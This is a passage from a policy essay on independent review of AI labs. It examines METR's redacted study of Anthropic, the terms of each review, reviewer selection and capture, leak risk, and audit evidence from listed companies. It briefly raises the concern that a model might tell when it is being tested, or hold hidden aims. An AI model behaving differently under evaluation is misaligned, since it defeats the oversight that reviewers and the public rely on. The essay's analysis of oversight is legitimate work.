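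The redactions are a bigger problem because the hidden evidence is ambiguous. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Another expert with the same documents might therefore have reached a different estimate. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is also redacted, so outsiders cannot check one of the most important conclusions, that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

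On November 27, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter of December 4, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, conceded that the redactions made them hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

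The same day, Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Byrne accepted that there was a case for not publishing secrets, but argued that Anthropic could still show them privately to a committee whose job is to scrutinize the industry. The argument is strong because Anthropic's stated reason concerns what competitors could learn. A confidential copy would still add some risk of a leak, and committee members would need expert help to interpret the data.

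### How METR's terms have changed

The right to publish has varied from one METR review to the next, as has the material METR could use.

In September 2026, METR (2026) summarized its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic did not veto or redact anything, and its comments led METR to make only minor changes.

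| Published | METR's material | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| September 1, 2026 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten business days of access to the model | Could review and edit; METR approved the result |
| October 20, 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could redact or veto |
| November 5, 2026 | Eleven weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact non-public information; METR could disclose that it had, and whether its findings depended on it |

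A veto can distort the public record. If a lab commissions ten reviews, three of which are critical, and blocks two of the critical ones, the public sees eight reviews, seven of them favorable. Even if the lab never uses the veto, reviewers who know about it may soften their criticism to get it published. Under the November terms, Anthropic could still remove evidence but could not hide that it had done so.

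However, better terms did not produce a more complete public document. The October review had no redactions because METR had worked only from the risk report, whereas the November study had many because METR had seen much more. A reader who judged METR's access by the number of redactions would wrongly conclude that it had seen more in October.

METR has accepted weaker conditions partly to get reviews started. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on redacted and unredacted drafts, which let METR compare what Anthropic knew with what it planned to publish. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up against a developer who tried to game the review.

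### Early reviews and thorough ones

A review can influence a release only if it happens beforehand, but some of the best evidence appears afterwards. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. METR's main disagreement was over Anthropic's tests of the model's behavior, which might have missed problems if the model could tell that it was being tested.

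By contrast, METR finished its assessment of Mythos 5.1 in time for the release, but relied mostly on scores and answers that Anthropic supplied. A lab could ease this trade-off by keeping reviewers in place permanently, so that they already understand its data when a new model appears.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It was also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

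### Who picks the reviewer, and who has to answer

Anthropic chose the reviewer in each of these cases. In September 2026, it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

A lab can bias an outside review through its choice of reviewer, even if every reviewer is honest. Suppose five equally skilled reviewers would each estimate a risk without bias, but with random errors of typically 10 percentage points. On average, the lowest of the five estimates will be about 12 points too low. A lab that knew the reviewers well enough to pick the one least worried about the risk could get that estimate without asking for any changes.

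Reviewers also need some way to make a lab respond. In response to METR's criticism of the February risk report, including the report's use of the survey of 16 staff, Anthropic prepared changes, which METR also reviewed. METR (2026) told readers to rely on its original review because that review judged the version METR first received. This is good practice, because otherwise a lab could use a reviewer's comments to fix its argument and leave no visible record of the mistake.

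But METR could not have insisted on the changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the embedded evaluators he proposed to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. Mowshowitz favors using Congress's legal powers instead, and endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena Anthropic for the full study and whatever else the company knows.

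### Auditors inside and outside the lab

Companies have long used two kinds of auditor to check their records and controls. Internal auditors are employees who usually report to the board instead of to the managers they examine. Third-party auditors work for another organization.

An internal audit team at an AI lab could look at everything without waiting for permission or sending secrets outside. It could also do dull checks that nobody else has a reason to do, such as listing every place where a model runs and confirming that the filters work there. This check might have exposed the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms within weeks.

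An internal audit team would still share its colleagues' habits and employer. Like the engineers in Vaughan's account of NASA, the auditors could get used to a danger that would alarm a newcomer. They might also hesitate to report a finding outside the company, especially after the disputed dismissals at OpenAI.

Anthropic has tried using its model Claude as an internal reviewer, and its August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. A model can read a long report in minutes, but it is a poor choice for judging whether models like itself have hidden aims.

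Third-party auditors can ask several labs the same questions, which no internal team can do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in a trial assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, none of the four had redacted anything important to its conclusions. This shows that a company can give a reviewer access without hiding most of the key evidence, though this subject may have involved fewer commercial secrets than others would.

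Outside review would require a modest number of staff. METR's study of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. Repeating it every quarter at four labs would take roughly 440 person-weeks a year, or nine or ten full-time people. Covering four kinds of risk would take about 40 people. Finding that many qualified people the labs have not already hired would be harder than paying them. Gyges considers METR too small for the job Amodei has described.

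Gyges's other main objection is capture, meaning that a reviewer comes to share the interests of the company it reviews. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit.

Money is a smaller concern. Anthropic did not pay METR for the study, and it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But METR states on its website that AI companies have given it access to their models and free use of them. It uses the models for research and engineering as well as evaluations, so losing that support would hurt its work.

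METR's record offers some reassurance about its independence. It has publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and it reached a more worrying conclusion about the threshold than Anthropic had published. It also agreed with Anthropic's overall risk rating in three reviews, which covered the Opus 4.6 sabotage report and the February and August assessments of automated research. Those agreements are weak evidence either way. A captured reviewer would agree every time, but if a lab's ratings are right 80% of the time, a perfectly accurate reviewer would also agree three times in a row about half the time (0.8^3).

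The risk of leaks is the most direct argument for redaction. In March 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes that neither attack reached sensitive information, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

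The risk of a leak grows with each reviewer a lab admits. If each reviewer has a 2% chance of leaking secrets in a given year, the chance that at least one of five will do so is almost 10%. A lab could reduce the risk by letting reviewers study the most sensitive data only on its own premises, but they would then depend on the lab for their tools as well as their evidence.

### Do better controls make forecasts more accurate?

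No study shows that auditing improves AI labs' forecasts, but evidence from listed companies is relevant. American law requires their managers to report whether the company's internal controls (the procedures that keep its financial records accurate) are effective. *Internal Control and Management Guidance* (Feng, Li and McVay, 2009) found that managers of firms with ineffective controls gave less accurate earnings forecasts.

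They reason that managers base forecasts on internal reports, so errors in the reports carry over to the forecasts. A small error in reported sales can cause a large error in forecast profit. Suppose a firm has sales of $100 million, costs of $90 million and a profit of $10 million. If faulty records overstate sales by 2%, a manager who relies on them will expect a profit of $12 million, which is 20% too high.

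The correlation alone does not show that weak controls caused the errors. Firms with weak controls tend to be smaller, younger or reorganizing, and any of these can make earnings harder to predict. Poor managers could also produce both bad records and bad forecasts. But Feng and colleagues found that the effect was about three times as large when the weakness involved revenue or the cost of goods sold, the figures managers are most likely to use in an earnings forecast. Poor management in general would not obviously produce that pattern, so at least part of the relationship is probably causal.

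The same mechanism helps explain Anthropic's clearest miss. A reviewer could have approved the reasoning behind the February rating for chemical and biological weapons without learning that the filters were off on the contractor platforms.

Feng and colleagues compared firms with good and bad controls, though, not firms with and without outside auditors. Their result supports fixing the records behind a forecast, whoever checks them. A lab could test the value of an audit more directly by randomly choosing half of its safeguard forecasts, having auditors verify the inputs to that half, and comparing both halves with the results of staged attacks.
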